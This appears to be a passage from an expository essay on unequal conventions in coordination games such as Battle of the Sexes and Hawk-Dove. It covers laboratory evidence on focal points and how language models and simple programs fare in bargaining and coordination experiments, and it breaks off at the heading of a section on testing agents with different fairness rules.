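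Suppose the drivers have a convention that whoever is going downhill yields. The downhill driver then gets 0.5 and the uphill driver gets 1.5. Compared with the mixed equilibrium, their total rises from 1.5 to 2 because they never get stuck, but the uphill driver is 0.75 better off and the downhill driver is 0.25 worse off.

Here the downhill driver's skill at finding conventions can leave her worse off. If the other driver knows that she comes from a country without the rule, they are back in the mixed equilibrium and she gets 0.75 on average. If he knows that she understands the rule, he drives on and she gets 0.5. He gains from her skill at her expense, so he has exploited it.

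Learning the rule hurts her only because he responds to what she knows. If he drove on regardless of what she knew, and she still yielded half the time, they would get stuck half the time and she would average 0.25. Learning the rule would raise her payoff to 0.5. So a newcomer to a place where everyone follows an unequal convention has good reason to learn it, even if she would be better off in a place without one.

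### What separates the two games

The convention helps Ben and hurts the downhill driver because, when both players give way, the result is different in the two cases. If Ann and Ben each go to the other's favourite concert, they miss each other, but if both drivers pull over, they get past without trouble.

Changing only the payoff for both yielding turns one game into the other. In this table, a player who yields alone still gets 0.5, a player who goes while the other yields gets 1.5, and two players who both go get nothing:

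| Payoff to each if both yield | Average with no convention | Yielding side's payoff under the convention |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

The first row is Battle of the Sexes with shares of 1.5 and 0.5, if "yielding" means choosing the other player's favourite. The last row is the narrow road.

The threshold is 0.5 because a player's two options have the same average payoff in a mixed equilibrium. The yielding side therefore earns what she would earn by always yielding, which is 0.5 when her partner goes and the amount in the first column when he yields too. Under a convention he always goes, so she earns 0.5. This leaves her better off than the mixed equilibrium if the amount in the first column is below 0.5, and worse off if it is above. She gains from a convention, then, only if she wants her partner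 to follow it too. The same reasoning applies to any two-player game with two options each that has a mixed equilibrium.

In *Rights, Co-operation and Welfare*, Sugden (2005) uses a similar condition to explain why people come to see some rules as moral. He argues that a rule is likely to acquire moral force if almost everyone follows it and anyone who follows it benefits when the people he deals with follow it too. Ben's convention meets the second condition, since once he is at the Bach concert, he wants Ann there. The downhill driver's convention doesn't, because she would rather the other driver pulled over as well. Lewis's fourth condition, that everyone who conforms wants the rest to conform, excludes her convention for the same reason.

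The claim that no partner can exploit coordination skill therefore holds for some games where the players' interests don't fully align. If the alternative is the mixed equilibrium, the claim holds for Ben but fails for the downhill driver.

### Compared with what

Other comparisons give different answers. The table shows what the disfavoured side would get in each game:

| Situation | Ben | Downhill driver |
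|---|---|---|
| The players fail to coordinate | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed equilibrium | 1.2 | 0.75 |
| The unequal convention | 2 | 0.5 |
| An equal split | 2.5 | 1 |
| The rival convention | 3 | 1.5 |

People without a convention still match sometimes, so comparing a convention with complete failure overstates its benefit. The mixed equilibrium allows for these lucky matches, but real people are unlikely to choose with exactly those probabilities. Schelling used the same payoffs in a game of heads or tails, and calculated that two people choosing by coin toss would average $1.25. If Ann and Ben are equally likely to insist on their favourites, they can't meet more than half the time, so neither can average more than $1.25. Ben therefore gains from the convention whatever that probability is.

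Whether the downhill driver loses from the convention depends on how often drivers would yield without it. If each would yield with probability y, each would average 1 − (1 − y)². This is more than the 0.5 the downhill driver gets under the convention only if y is above about 29%. If drivers would yield less often than that, even the side that always yields is better off with the convention.

An equal split, a natural comparison for someone who thinks the convention unfair, would give Ben and the downhill driver 0.5 more each. But neither game has an equal equilibrium with a higher total payoff than the convention. Ann and Ben can't both get their favourite concert, and two drivers who expect each other to pull over would each do better to drive on. To split the payoff equally, the players need something such as a coin that both can see or a habit of taking turns. If they have it, the unequal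 convention gives the disfavoured side less than it could have had.

Comparing a convention with its rival is the harshest test, since under any unequal convention somebody would do better with its mirror image. If this alone counted as exploitation, Ann and Ben would have to reject both conventions. The disadvantaged player's complaint is especially weak in an example from Stastny and colleagues, where one equilibrium pays the players 15 and 10 and the other pays them 1 and 11. The second player would gain 1 from switching to the other equilibrium, but the first would lose 14, and the worse-off player would get 1 instead of 10.

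Whether a partner has exploited a skill depends on how the outcome compares with what would have happened without the skill. Two strangers who can't read the same cue will probably guess, so the mixed equilibrium is a reasonable baseline for them. But for the good follower who joined her colleague in the risky project, the right baseline was the rival convention, because without the skill she would have held out for the safe project, and he would have known it.

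### Accepting the lesser share

Even if Ben gains from the convention, he may wonder why he should be the one to settle for 2. The game theorists Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa thought that reasoning couldn't resolve such a game. Ben has the same reasons to choose Stravinsky as Ann has to choose Bach, so it seemed inevitable to them that both would lose.

Schelling replied that the situation is symmetrical only in its payoffs, because the details that make an option salient can also favour one player. For example, Isoni and colleagues suggest that if the players are called King and Duke, both may expect the King to get his way. Schelling argued that a rational player can discipline himself to "accept the lesser share" if the cue favours the other player. The players couldn't use a cue that favoured neither of them to choose a concert, so refusing every cue that favours one side means giving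 up on coordination.

Ben might suggest reading the alphabet backwards, which is no less fair and puts Stravinsky first. Schelling considered a similar proposal about an arrow. Two people could agree to go where its feathers point, but if that were as natural as following the head, the arrow would be useless to them.

He also defended players who accept far less than half. Suppose two people can have $100 if they agree how to divide it, and they readily settle on $80 for A and $20 for B. Harsanyi had assumed that a rational bargainer wouldn't expect a rational opponent to concede more than he would himself, which rules out this split. Schelling asked what mistake B had made, since B expected A to demand $80, knew that A expected him to take $20, and was right about both. So B can be rational to accept, given what both expect. But the same argument would support $99 for A and $1 for B, or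 $20 for A and $80 for B, so it gives B no reason to be content with the expectations themselves.

In another of Schelling's examples, which is closer to the narrow road, two drivers who dislike each other approach a crossing in a desert where no traffic law applies. The driver on the other's left may still slow down, because both know that he would usually have to give way and neither wants an emergency stop. Schelling thought that this driver should be grateful for the rule, although it discriminates against him. Whether he should be depends on what happens when both drivers slow down. He is better off with the rule if each then sits waiting for the other, but he might do better without it if they usually settle who goes first with a wave.

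*Novel evidence of team reasoning in spatially-framed experimental bargaining games* notes that Schelling's argument requires the conflict to be small compared with the gains from coordinating. Ben's gain of 0.8 gives him a reason to follow the cue, but someone who gains 0.09 while the other player gains 100 times as much loses very little by refusing. In laboratory games, people often ignore cues even when the conflict is much smaller than this.

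### Refusing in order to change the cue

Schelling's argument takes the cue as given. On a single evening, Ben can't do better than follow it, because he gets nothing if he goes to Stravinsky while Ann goes to Bach. But if they go out every week, he can keep going to Stravinsky until Ann gives in, which would make Stravinsky the new precedent.

Ben loses 2 each week he refuses and gains 1 each week under the new convention. If Ann gives in after n weeks, he comes out ahead only if they go out for more than 2n weeks after that. The downhill driver has a stronger incentive to refuse if she keeps meeting the same driver on the same road. She loses 0.5 each time she refuses and gains 1 each time she wins, so after n refusals she needs only n/2 more meetings to recover her losses.

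But Ann may see what Ben is doing. She loses 3 a week during the standoff, but if she expects him to tire of it first, she will keep going to Bach. The fight over the convention is therefore a game of Chicken, even though the original game was Battle of the Sexes.

Ben could try to weaken the cue instead. In one of Schelling's puzzles, two people with incomes of $100 and $150 had to cover a $25 tax without communicating. If their offers fell short, each had to pay the full $25. Most chose to pay in proportion to income, $10 and $15. When Schelling added details about family size and spending habits, most split the tax equally, which saved the richer person $2.50. He suggested that a bargainer who dislikes the obvious outcome might deliberately confuse the issue in this way.

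The tactic is risky for Ben. He gains only if a better cue survives the extra details, and if no cue survives, his payoff falls from 2 to 1.2. Without any cue, the downhill driver's payoff rises from 0.5 to 0.75. A partner who yields under the convention in Chicken can therefore have a reason to make conventions harder to find, which nobody has in a common-interest game.

An AI agent that has learned to match its partners only in common-interest games has never encountered a cue that benefits its partner at the agent's expense, so it may well follow one without checking whether it should. Dafoe and colleagues expected much research on cooperation to focus on pure common interest, and argued that the field would also need work on mixed motives, where trust, deception and commitment become problems.

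### Possession as a convention

Biologists study contests over food or territory with a version of Chicken called Hawk-Dove. Suppose two animals, or two people, want something worth 2. A hawk fights for it, and a dove backs down from a fight. Two doves share it and get 1 each. A hawk facing a dove gets all of it, and two hawks fight so fiercely that each gets −2 on average.

In the mixed equilibrium, each player acts as a dove two-thirds of the time. A dove then earns an average of 1 × 2/3 = 2/3, and a hawk earns an average of 2 × 2/3 − 2 × 1/3 = 2/3. One encounter in nine ends in a fight.

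In the "bourgeois" strategy, named by the biologist John Maynard Smith, players fight for what they hold and back down when someone else holds it. If everyone does this, the holder gets 2, the newcomer gets nothing, and nobody fights. No one gains by changing strategy alone, since a newcomer who fought would get −2 and a holder who shared would get 1. The opposite rule, where holders give way to newcomers, would be just as stable in this game.

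In any one encounter, the newcomer gets 0, compared with 2/3 in the mixed equilibrium. But the same person may be the newcomer in one encounter and the holder in another. If you are the holder in a fraction h of your encounters, you average 2h, so the convention is better for you if h is more than one third. If you are the holder half the time, you average 1, which is 50% more than in the mixed equilibrium.

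People who rarely hold anything lose by the convention, yet they still do best to follow it, because fighting a determined holder is worse than walking away. In *Property*, another chapter of the same book, Sugden (2005) takes up David Hume's claim that the law of property is at root a convention that arose gradually, and asks whether self-interested people with no legal system could develop self-enforcing property rules. Hawk-Dove suggests that they could, but also that such a rule can last without benefiting everyone who keeps it. By Sugden's test for moral force, people have a reason to want others to keep the rule if they expect to be holders fairly often, but someone who is always the newcomer has none.

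In an interview with the American Economic Association, Sugden suggested that the superpowers may have had a similar understanding during the Cold War. The United States didn't intervene when the Soviet Union invaded Hungary in 1956, and the Soviet Union backed down in the Cuban Missile Crisis six years later. Each may have been yielding in the other's sphere of influence. If so, each side yielded once and got its way once, which is how an unequal convention can benefit both parties, though Hungary was not a party to this one.

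Human property is also more complicated than the bourgeois rule. Hartley (2019), in *The continuing evolution of ownership*, points out that people seldom keep what they are the first to acquire. They usually pass it to other members of their community, to those in command, or to whoever has a contractual right to it. For example, a farm worker is the first to hold the apples she picks, but they belong to the owner of the orchard. When a convention assigns roles by social position, the same people may always have to yield.

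## What experiments show when interests conflict

Ben gains 0.8 by following alphabetical order to Ann's concert, so Schelling would expect him to do so. Experimenters have run many games like this one, usually with students playing for small sums of money. Cues that favour one player help people coordinate much less than neutral cues do, but they can strongly affect who gets the larger share when the players coordinate.

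### Matching when one player gets more

Most people chose X when a match on X or Y paid each player $5. In *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (2008), Vincent Crawford, Uri Gneezy and Yuval Rottenstreich describe what happened when they raised one player's payoff. A match on X now paid one player $5 and the other a little more, and a match on Y did the reverse. In the instructions, which they reprint in a web appendix, both payoffs appear beside each option, so every player could see which option favoured whom. The survey by Isoni and colleagues gives the results:

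| Payoffs for a match | Players choosing X | Matching rate |
|---|---|---|
| $5 and $5 | 76% | 64% |
| $5.10 and $5 | 52% | 38% |
| $6 and $5 | 48% | 46% |
| $10 and $5 | 48% | 47% |

A ten-cent difference made the players match less often than they would have by tossing coins. Their average winnings fell from $3.20 to about $1.92.

If 52% of the players in each role had chosen X, pairs would have matched about half the time. The rate was lower because players in the two roles tended to choose different options. Assuming equal numbers in each role, about 27% of the players whom X favoured chose it, compared with about 77% of the others. Most people picked the option that was better for their partner, which economists call the "after you" pattern. With $6 or $10 on offer, most players in each role instead chose the option that was better for themselves, and pairs still failed to match more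 than half the time.

A player should give way if she thinks her partner is more likely to insist on his own favourite than he would be in the mixed equilibrium. That probability is L/(L + S), where L is the larger payoff and S the smaller. With S at $5, it is 50.5% when L is $5.10, 54.5% when L is $6 and 66.7% when L is $10. A player who thinks her partner has a 53% chance of insisting should give way when the payoffs differ by ten cents and insist when they differ by a dollar. If her partner thinks the same about her, they fail to coordinate in both cases.

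Crawford and colleagues suggested this kind of level-k reasoning as an explanation. *Novel evidence of team reasoning in spatially-framed experimental bargaining games* mentions another possibility, that some people will give up money for the good of the pair. On either explanation, selfishness isn't the only obstacle, since two considerate players can also fail to coordinate.

### The bargaining table

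*Focal points in tacit bargaining problems* (Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues, 2013) used a cue that, unlike the labels X and Y, is connected with the players. Two players see a nine-by-nine grid with their bases on opposite sides and discs worth stated sums of money in between. Without communicating, each player claims the discs she wants. If both claim the same disc, neither wins anything. Otherwise, each wins the value of the discs she claimed.

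When the two discs are worth £6 and £5, the game is Battle of the Sexes, because both players want the £6 disc but would rather take the £5 disc than get nothing. In some layouts, each player was closer to a different disc, which suggested that each should take the closer one. In others, both discs were equally far from both players, so the players could not use distance to choose.

The table shows players' expected winnings as a share of the money available. With two discs, this share is close to the matching rate. The last column is calculated from these shares.

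| Values of the two discs | Share won without the cue | Share won with the cue | Average winnings per player without the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| £5 and £5 | 46.7% | 84.4% | £2.34 |
| £6 and £5 | 48.6% | 64.8% | £2.67 |
| £8 and £3 | 45.7% | 51.4% | £2.51 |
| £10 and £1 | 35.0% | 36.9% | £1.93 |

Distance helped players coordinate a great deal when the discs were equal, and still helped when the conflict was small. In the game with £6 and £5, 76% of players on the left and 78% on the right claimed the nearer disc. The benefit shrank as the shares became more unequal, and with £10 and £1 it was too small to distinguish from chance.

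On these figures, a convention that everyone followed would leave the disfavoured player worse off. With discs worth £10 and £1, players without a cue averaged £1.93. If both always took the nearer disc, the player next to the £1 disc would get £1, so being able to read the cue would lose her 93 pence. Her partner would gain £8.07, so he would have exploited her skill.

In the mixed equilibrium, by contrast, even the disfavoured side would gain from a convention. Players without a cue both go for the £10 disc most of the time and average only 91 pence, less than the £1 that the convention would give the disfavoured side. Real players gave way more often and averaged more, so they had more to lose from a convention. Two players who each insist on the larger disc half the time average a quarter of the two discs' combined value. A convention can therefore leave the disfavoured side worse off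 if the larger disc is worth more than three times the smaller. In the two less unequal games, the smaller disc is worth more than players averaged without a cue, so both sides would gain from the convention.

Nobody in the experiment is known to have suffered this loss, since the cue barely changed the result in the most unequal game. But it suggests that people who ignore a very unequal cue aren't necessarily making a mistake. An agent trained to follow every cue would take the £1.

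Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues also used tables with four and eight discs. In some of these games the players could take £5 each, and in others an extra £1 on one disc made an equal split impossible. People claimed the discs on their own side in both kinds of game, and did better than when distance gave no guidance. The extra £1 weakened the effect but didn't remove it. Cautious players could also leave the discs near the middle unclaimed, giving up some money to make an overlap less likely.

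### Conflict of interest and inequality

Unlike in a pure coordination game, the players in Battle of the Sexes prefer different options, and whichever option they match on, one of them gets less than the other. Either difference could be what stops people from following a cue.

*The pizza night game* (Isoni, Sugden and Zheng, 2020) separates unequal payoffs from conflicting interests. An Italian couple always have pizza on Saturdays and must meet at one of two pizzerias without talking beforehand. One pizzeria is Italian, so it stands out. The wife enjoys pizza more than the husband does, but each likes both places equally. He gets less than she does wherever they meet, but they have no reason to disagree about where to go.

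On the bargaining table, for example, both discs might be worth £17 to one player and £4 to the other. Even with a gap that large, players agreed more often than in Battle of the Sexes, though somewhat less often than in pure coordination games. When one option was better for both players, inequality didn't stop them from choosing it. Isoni, Sugden and Zheng concluded that conflict of interest is the main barrier to coordination.

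People apparently find it easier to accept getting less than their partner than getting less than they might have had. The husband on pizza night has no better alternative, but the player next to the £5 disc would get £6 under the opposite rule.

Unequal payoffs can make coordination harder even when the players' interests don't conflict. In 2016 Zoe Bett, Anders Poulsen and Odile Poulsen offered pairs a choice between an option paying 7 and 6 and another paying 6 each. The second player gets 6 either way, so the unequal option leaves nobody worse off. Only 60% of people in each role chose it, so two players would match 52% of the time. When the equal option paid less than 6 each, the great majority chose the unequal one.

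### Attempts to restore matching

Schelling thought that players would follow an unfavourable cue if they had enough to gain from coordinating. Melanie Parravano and Odile Poulsen (2015) tested this with payoffs one tenth and three times the size of those in the Crawford experiment. Larger stakes made people more likely to choose the salient label in pure coordination games, but not in Battle of the Sexes. This fits the calculation for giving way, since multiplying L and S by the same number leaves the threshold L/(L + S) unchanged. An experimenter can make a conflict less important only by making it smaller relative to the gains from matching.

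Laboratory games may also exaggerate conflict by telling players exactly what everyone stands to gain. In *Focal points and payoff information in tacit bargaining*, Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2019) expected people to follow cues more readily if they weren't sure that their interests conflicted. In one version of the bargaining table, each player knew what the discs were worth to her but not to her partner. In another, neither player knew which disc was worth more to whom.

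Hiding the conflict didn't help much. Players who knew only their own payoffs coordinated no better than in Battle of the Sexes, and possibly worse. They seem to have found it hard to ignore their own payoffs, although knowing them couldn't help them coordinate. Players who knew neither person's payoffs got more help from the cue, but still less than in a pure coordination game. If AI agents behaved as people do, two agents that keep their owners' preferences private might still have trouble coordinating.

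Making the cue more conspicuous worked better. Rojo Arjona, Sitzia and Zheng (2022), in *Overcoming coordination failure in games with focal points*, asked pairs to choose the same slice of a pie with one red slice and one, two, six or ten white ones. One white slice paid the same amounts as the red one, but with the two players' payoffs swapped. In the conflict games, the payoffs ranged from £10.10 and £10 to £15 and £6.

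As the number of slices rose from two to eleven, the proportion of people choosing red rose by about 20%, both in the pure coordination game and in games with a constant degree of conflict. People still chose red less often when there was conflict, and adding slices made little difference when some options were more unequal than others. Each of these 210 people saw only one type of pie.

In a second experiment, 98 people saw all four types. They chose red more often than the first group in almost all the games, and the number of slices no longer mattered. Rojo Arjona and colleagues think that people who noticed how useful the red slice was in the obvious cases applied the idea to the less obvious ones. If so, people can learn to follow a cue even when interests conflict, and a developer could presumably train an AI agent to do the same. The agent would then match its partner more often, but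 it would also accept the smaller share whenever the cue pointed to it.

Other changes also reduced the problem without removing it. In a 2021 experiment that Rojo Arjona and colleagues describe, Stefan Penczynski and colleagues split the payoffs so that the part the players had in common was easy to see, and coordination improved. Stefania Sitzia and Jiwei Zheng (2019) had teams of two make each player's choice, and the teams followed the cue more often than individuals did, especially when the difference in payoffs was small.

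An equal option can also help players coordinate. Faillo and colleagues gave people three options. One paid 10 to the first player and 9 to the second, another paid the reverse, and the third paid 9 and 8. Only 5.6% chose the third option. When it paid 9 to each player instead, 69% chose it, which implies a matching rate of at least 48%. Similarly, Crawford and colleagues found that, with three options, a salient label helped most when it marked an option that paid both players the same.

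How people respond may also depend on where they come from. Matthew Jackson and Yiqing Xing (2014) gave Indian and American players two unequal options and an equal one that paid each player an amount between the two unequal payoffs. When no option was highlighted, the equal one was the most popular. Indian players were more likely than Americans to follow a cue highlighting an unequal option, while Americans responded more strongly when the equal option was highlighted. An agent that has learned to match players from one country might therefore misjudge how willing a partner from the other is to accept the smaller share.

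### Who gets the larger share

Cues attached to the players can do more than cues attached to the options. Russell Cooper and colleagues (1993) ran a Battle of the Sexes game in which each player got 600 points for a match on her favourite and 200 for a match on her partner's. The survey by Isoni and colleagues reports how often the two players ended up at the outcome that one of them, called Row, preferred:

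| What the players were told | Matches on Row's favourite |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 19% |
| Row chooses first, but the partner won't see the choice | 62% |
| Row could have ended the game for 100 points each | 63% |
| Row can send a message that doesn't bind her | 96% |

The number of matches on Row's favourite outcome tripled when she chose first without her partner seeing the choice. It also tripled when she could end the game for 100 points before choosing. Choosing first gives Row no strategic advantage if her partner can't see the choice. Ending the game for 100 points is worse for her than either way of matching, so passing up that option doesn't indicate what she will do next. Both changes probably worked because they made Row stand out.

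The message gave Row even more influence. She took the larger share almost every time and her partner went along, but he also gained from hearing her. In the mixed equilibrium, each player averages 150 points and 18.75% of games end at Row's favourite outcome, very close to the 19% that Cooper and colleagues observed without messages. With messages, Row averaged at least 576 points and her partner at least 192, so he gained at least 42 points and she gained about ten times as much. This is convention-setting in its simplest form, and it produced the most reliable coordination of any of these experiments.

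A player's gender can serve as a cue. Håkan Holm (2000) told Swedish students whether their partner was male or female. Both men and women insisted on their own favourite more often when they faced a woman. This made matching easier in mixed pairs, and the man was more likely to get the larger share. Two women were more likely to fail to match, because both insisted. An American sample showed the effect among women but not men. Isoni and colleagues point out that Holm used the players' real gender, so the results may reflect attitudes to women as well as the search for a cue.

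The disfavoured side sometimes concedes more than the favoured side asks for. In a 1992 experiment by Mehta and colleagues, two players each got four cards from a pack of four aces and four twos. The four aces together were worth £10, so the players had to pool them and divide the money. Each player named a sum without knowing the other's choice, and both got what they asked for if the total did not exceed £10. When each held two aces, 95% asked for £5.

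When the aces were split three to one, about half the players in each position still asked for £5. Among those with one ace, 33% asked for only £2.50, in proportion to their aces. Among those with three aces, only 12% asked for the matching £7.50, and 24% asked for £6. If a player with one ace asked for £2.50 and her partner asked for £5, the cue cost her £2.50 compared with an equal split, and her partner didn't collect it.

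What players know about each other's payoffs can also change how they divide the gains. Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan (1982) had pairs bargain over 100 points, each worth a 1% chance of winning a prize, with a larger prize for one player than for the other. If the prizes are $20 and $5, an equal division of the points gives the players average winnings of $10 and $2.50, while giving 20 points to the first player and 80 to the second gives each $4. Pairs tended to divide the points equally when the player with the smaller prize didn't know both prizes. When she did, agreements moved towards equal average winnings. Both divisions are natural focal points, and a player who knew that her prize was smaller could argue for the one that favoured her.

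Schelling expected cues to matter in open bargaining as well, because at the last moment the players would have to rely on them. In a 2014 experiment, Isoni and colleagues gave pairs 90 seconds at the bargaining table and showed each player the other's claims as they changed. The players rarely left a disc unclaimed and divided the money as equally as the discs allowed, so communication solved most of the matching problem. Distance mattered only when several divisions left equally little unclaimed and were equally even, and then it influenced who got the larger share.

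The 2025 experiment in *Novel evidence of team reasoning* changed one rule of the bargaining table so that players lost only the discs both had claimed and kept the rest of their claims. Under this rule, claiming every disc could never lower a player's payoff, whatever her partner did, so anyone looking only for her own best choice would claim them all. A team reasoner would claim only her part of the least unequal division.

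In the experiment, 100 people played 24 such games. The proportion who claimed everything ranged from 35% to 63% across the games and exceeded half in only four of them. Most of the others claimed exactly the share that team reasoning suggests, and people were more likely to claim near discs than far ones. Some players also turned down an advantage that the cue gave them, as the holders of three aces did.

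A partner who claims every disc can hurt a player who follows the cue, without gaining anything himself. Suppose the discs are worth £6 and £5, and she follows the cue by claiming only the £6 disc. If he claims both, neither of them gets the £6 disc and he gets £5, the same as if he had claimed only the £5 disc. He profits from claiming everything only if she leaves some of her share unclaimed, as cautious players sometimes do when there are more than two discs.

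### AI systems

Aharon and colleagues had language models play a version of the bargaining table in which each player assigns every disc to one of the two players. If they assign a disc to the same player, that player gets its value. If they disagree, both lose 20% of its value. The human choices came from 93 students whom Dor Mizrahi and colleagues had tested in 2020. Aharon and colleagues calculated what would have happened if a model or a simple program had taken one player's seat. The table shows total points over all the games:

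| Who takes the first seat | First seat's points | Student partner's points |
|---|---|---|
| Another student | 23.8 | 27.6 |
| GPT-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI | 29.1 | 31.7 |
| A program that gives each disc to the nearer player | 31.7 | 33.9 |
| A program trained to maximise its own points | 36.1 | 16.0 |
| A program that claims every disc | 37.5 | −11.1 |

The language model did better than a student would have done in its seat, and its partner also did better than it would have with a student. In the second seat, the model scored 33.6 and the student 27.7, and the partner again did better with the model. The model behaved much like the program that follows the distance cue, and most of its advantage came from avoiding disagreements.

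Telling GPT-oss-120B to maximise its own payoff made little difference to the scores. With no special instructions, it averaged 28.5 points in the first seat and its partner averaged 32.0. When told to maximise its own payoff, it scored 27.3 and its partner 31.5. The smaller GPT-oss-20B also averaged 28.5 without special instructions, but its partner averaged only 18.8. The larger model's greater skill therefore benefited almost only its partner.

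This result depends on the agent's objective. The program trained to maximise its own points learned from the choices of 38 other students, using information such as how far each disc was from each player. Compared with a student in the same seat, it gained 12.3 points, while its partner lost 11.6. The total hardly changed, so the program's skill at predicting people mainly moved points from them to itself. The harm fell on its partner, whereas the claim that no partner can exploit coordination skill concerns harm to the player who has the skill.

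The program that claimed every disc did even better for itself without predicting anything, but it relied on the students leaving it some of the discs. Two copies of it would have disputed every disc and lost 20.8 points each. The students' choices were fixed in advance, and people who met such a partner repeatedly would probably change how they played.

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 language models from seven developers play 38 games, including two versions of Battle of the Sexes. A match gave one player a payoff of 10 and the other 7, and most games lasted ten rounds. Players who took turns getting the higher payoff would average 8.5 each per round. The models' coordination rates ranged from 62% to 85%, and models from the same developer behaved much alike. These rates are only a rough guide to how models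 handle a conflict over conventions, because they combine six games. The six include stag hunt, which has an option that is better for both players but riskier, and matching pennies, in which one player wants to match and the other doesn't.

The matching rate shows little about which player got more. Nine of the most capable models played only against fixed programs, and in Battle of the Sexes those programs always chose one option, always chose the other, or alternated. Against a partner that always chooses its own favourite, the best a model can do is give way every round. The model would then have a perfect matching rate but get 7 each round while its partner got 10.

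The models differed much more in games where they could gain by not cooperating. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. They also changed a lot between generations, falling from 50.3% to 1.5% among OpenAI's small models and rising from 8.3% to 56.8% among Google's Flash models. Testing only matching would have revealed little of this variation.

Affonso also used a game in which each player demands a share of 100 tokens and both get nothing if the demands add up to more than 100. Models that played one another demanded between 32% and 51% on average, and a model's rate of cooperation elsewhere didn't predict its demand. Two players who each ask for 32 tokens agree easily but leave 36 unclaimed, as the cautious players did with the aces.

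Taking turns is the obvious way to share the gains in a repeated Battle of the Sexes, but it requires a model to notice the pattern. Affonso's prompts follow the format of *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata and colleagues, 2025), which found that GPT-4 did poorly in this game, failing to match a partner that simply alternated between the two options. It coordinated better when the prompt asked it to predict the partner's move before choosing its own. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so this is weak evidence about current models. But the improvement shows that a model may be able to predict its partner's move and still fail to act on the prediction.

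## Fair rules for choosing a convention, and how flexible agents lose out

If Ann and Ben choose by alphabetical order, they always go to Bach, and Ben gets the smaller share. If they toss a coin that both can see, or take turns, each gets 2.5 an evening on average.

### A shared coin and taking turns

Suppose heads means Bach and tails means Stravinsky. After tails, Ann would rather hear Bach, but she knows that Ben is going to Stravinsky. She gets 2 by joining him and nothing by going to Bach, so she follows the coin. Ben has the same reason to follow it after heads.

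*Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (Aumann, 1987) gives the general definition. A random process picks a combination of actions and suggests to each player her own part. The arrangement is a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by ignoring her suggestion while the others follow theirs. A traffic light is an example, because the driver facing red stops when he expects the other driver to go.

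In some games, players do better when each is told privately what to do than when all see the same signal. In Aumann's version of Chicken, two drivers get 6 each if both yield. If one goes and the other yields, the one who goes gets 7 and the other gets 2. If both go, they crash and get nothing. A public coin that decides who goes gives each an average of 4.5, which is less than the 4.67 they get in the mixed equilibrium. Suppose instead that a device picks one of the three outcomes without a crash, each with the same probability, and tells each driver privately what to do. A driver who hears "go" knows that the other will yield, so he gets 7 by going and 6 by yielding. A driver who hears "yield" thinks the other is equally likely to yield or go, so he averages 4 by yielding and 3.5 by going. Both therefore follow the device, and each averages 5.

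Taking turns needs no device, but the players must meet repeatedly, agree on who goes first, and stay in sync. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a survey of AI agents, notes that people who play Battle of the Sexes repeatedly tend to take turns, whereas GPT-4 kept choosing its own preferred option. *FAIRGAME* (2025) found large differences between models of that period. Over repeated rounds, Claude 3.5 Sonnet came close to perfect coordination with a copy of itself, while Llama 3.1 405B stayed largely uncoordinated.

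A shared coin may be especially useful to copies of one AI system, because they tend to reason alike. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 language models, telling each that it was playing a copy of itself, once and without communication. When both players gained by choosing different actions, both copies of several small open models picked the same one and so did almost as badly as possible. GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash usually beat the equilibrium benchmark, but GPT-5.6 Luna achieved only about half the possible gain in Battle of the Sexes.

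### Whether people follow the coin

The coin settles Ann and Ben's game because every reasonable standard of fairness supports it. A welfare function is a rule for ranking outcomes for the group, such as by the largest total or the best result for the worse-off player. It is impartial if swapping the players doesn't change the ranking. Stastny and colleagues note that all impartial welfare functions endorse the coin in a symmetric game. In Ann and Ben's game, the total is 5 whether they flip the coin or simply choose one of the concerts, but the coin raises the worse-off player's average from 2 to 2.5.

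That equality holds only before the toss. Afterwards, one player has to go to the concert she likes less, and she may refuse. Anbarcı, Feltovich and Gürdal (2018), in *Payoff inequity reduces the effectiveness of correlated–equilibrium recommendations*, tested this with 288 people in Istanbul, mostly students. A computer picked one of the two ways to coordinate at random and suggested to each player her part. The last two columns are calculated from the players' average choices:

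| Payoffs to the favoured and the other player | Favoured players who followed | Other players who followed | Pairs coordinating with suggestions | Pairs coordinating without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 7 | 92% | 84% | 79% | 48% |
| 10 and 4 | 94% | 67% | 65% | 43% |
| 10 and 1 | 87% | 47% | 48% | 32% |
| 13 and 1 | 92% | 41% | 42% | 30% |

Anbarcı and colleagues suggest that players refused because they disliked getting less than their partner. Some people would rather both got nothing than take 1 while the partner took 13. But when players could choose whether to ask for suggestions, they asked 78% of the time, and about as often in the unequal games as in the others. People apparently like a fair lottery more before the draw than after they lose it.

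Forges and Ray (2024) review such experiments in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies* and conclude that a vast majority of people follow a mediator's suggestions. They also report that people coordinate better when the suggestions name the actions than when players must learn to interpret a code.

### When fair rules disagree

Now suppose that Bach is worth 4 to Ann and only 1 to Ben, while Stravinsky is worth 2 to each. Stastny and colleagues use these payoffs to show that a coin no longer settles everything:

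| | Ann | Ben | Total | Worse-off player | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bach | 4 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Stravinsky | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Fair coin | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

Bach gives the largest total, and Stravinsky gives the worse-off player the most. The last column is the product of the players' gains over no agreement, which the mathematician John Nash proposed maximising in bargaining. The coin has the highest product. If the coin came up Bach with probability p, the product would be (2 + 2p)(2 − p), which is largest when p is 1/2.

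The economists Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed that each side should get the same fraction of its best possible result. Their rule also favours the coin, since Ann's 3 is 75% of her best result and Ben's 1.5 is 75% of his.

Someone could defend any of these rules without being selfish. But if Ann chooses by the largest total and Ben chooses by the best result for the worse-off player, she goes to Bach, he goes to Stravinsky, and both get nothing. Stastny and colleagues call this normative disagreement. It is a particular danger for AI systems trained separately, since each developer may pick a sensible rule without knowing what the others picked.

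### Testing agents with different rules

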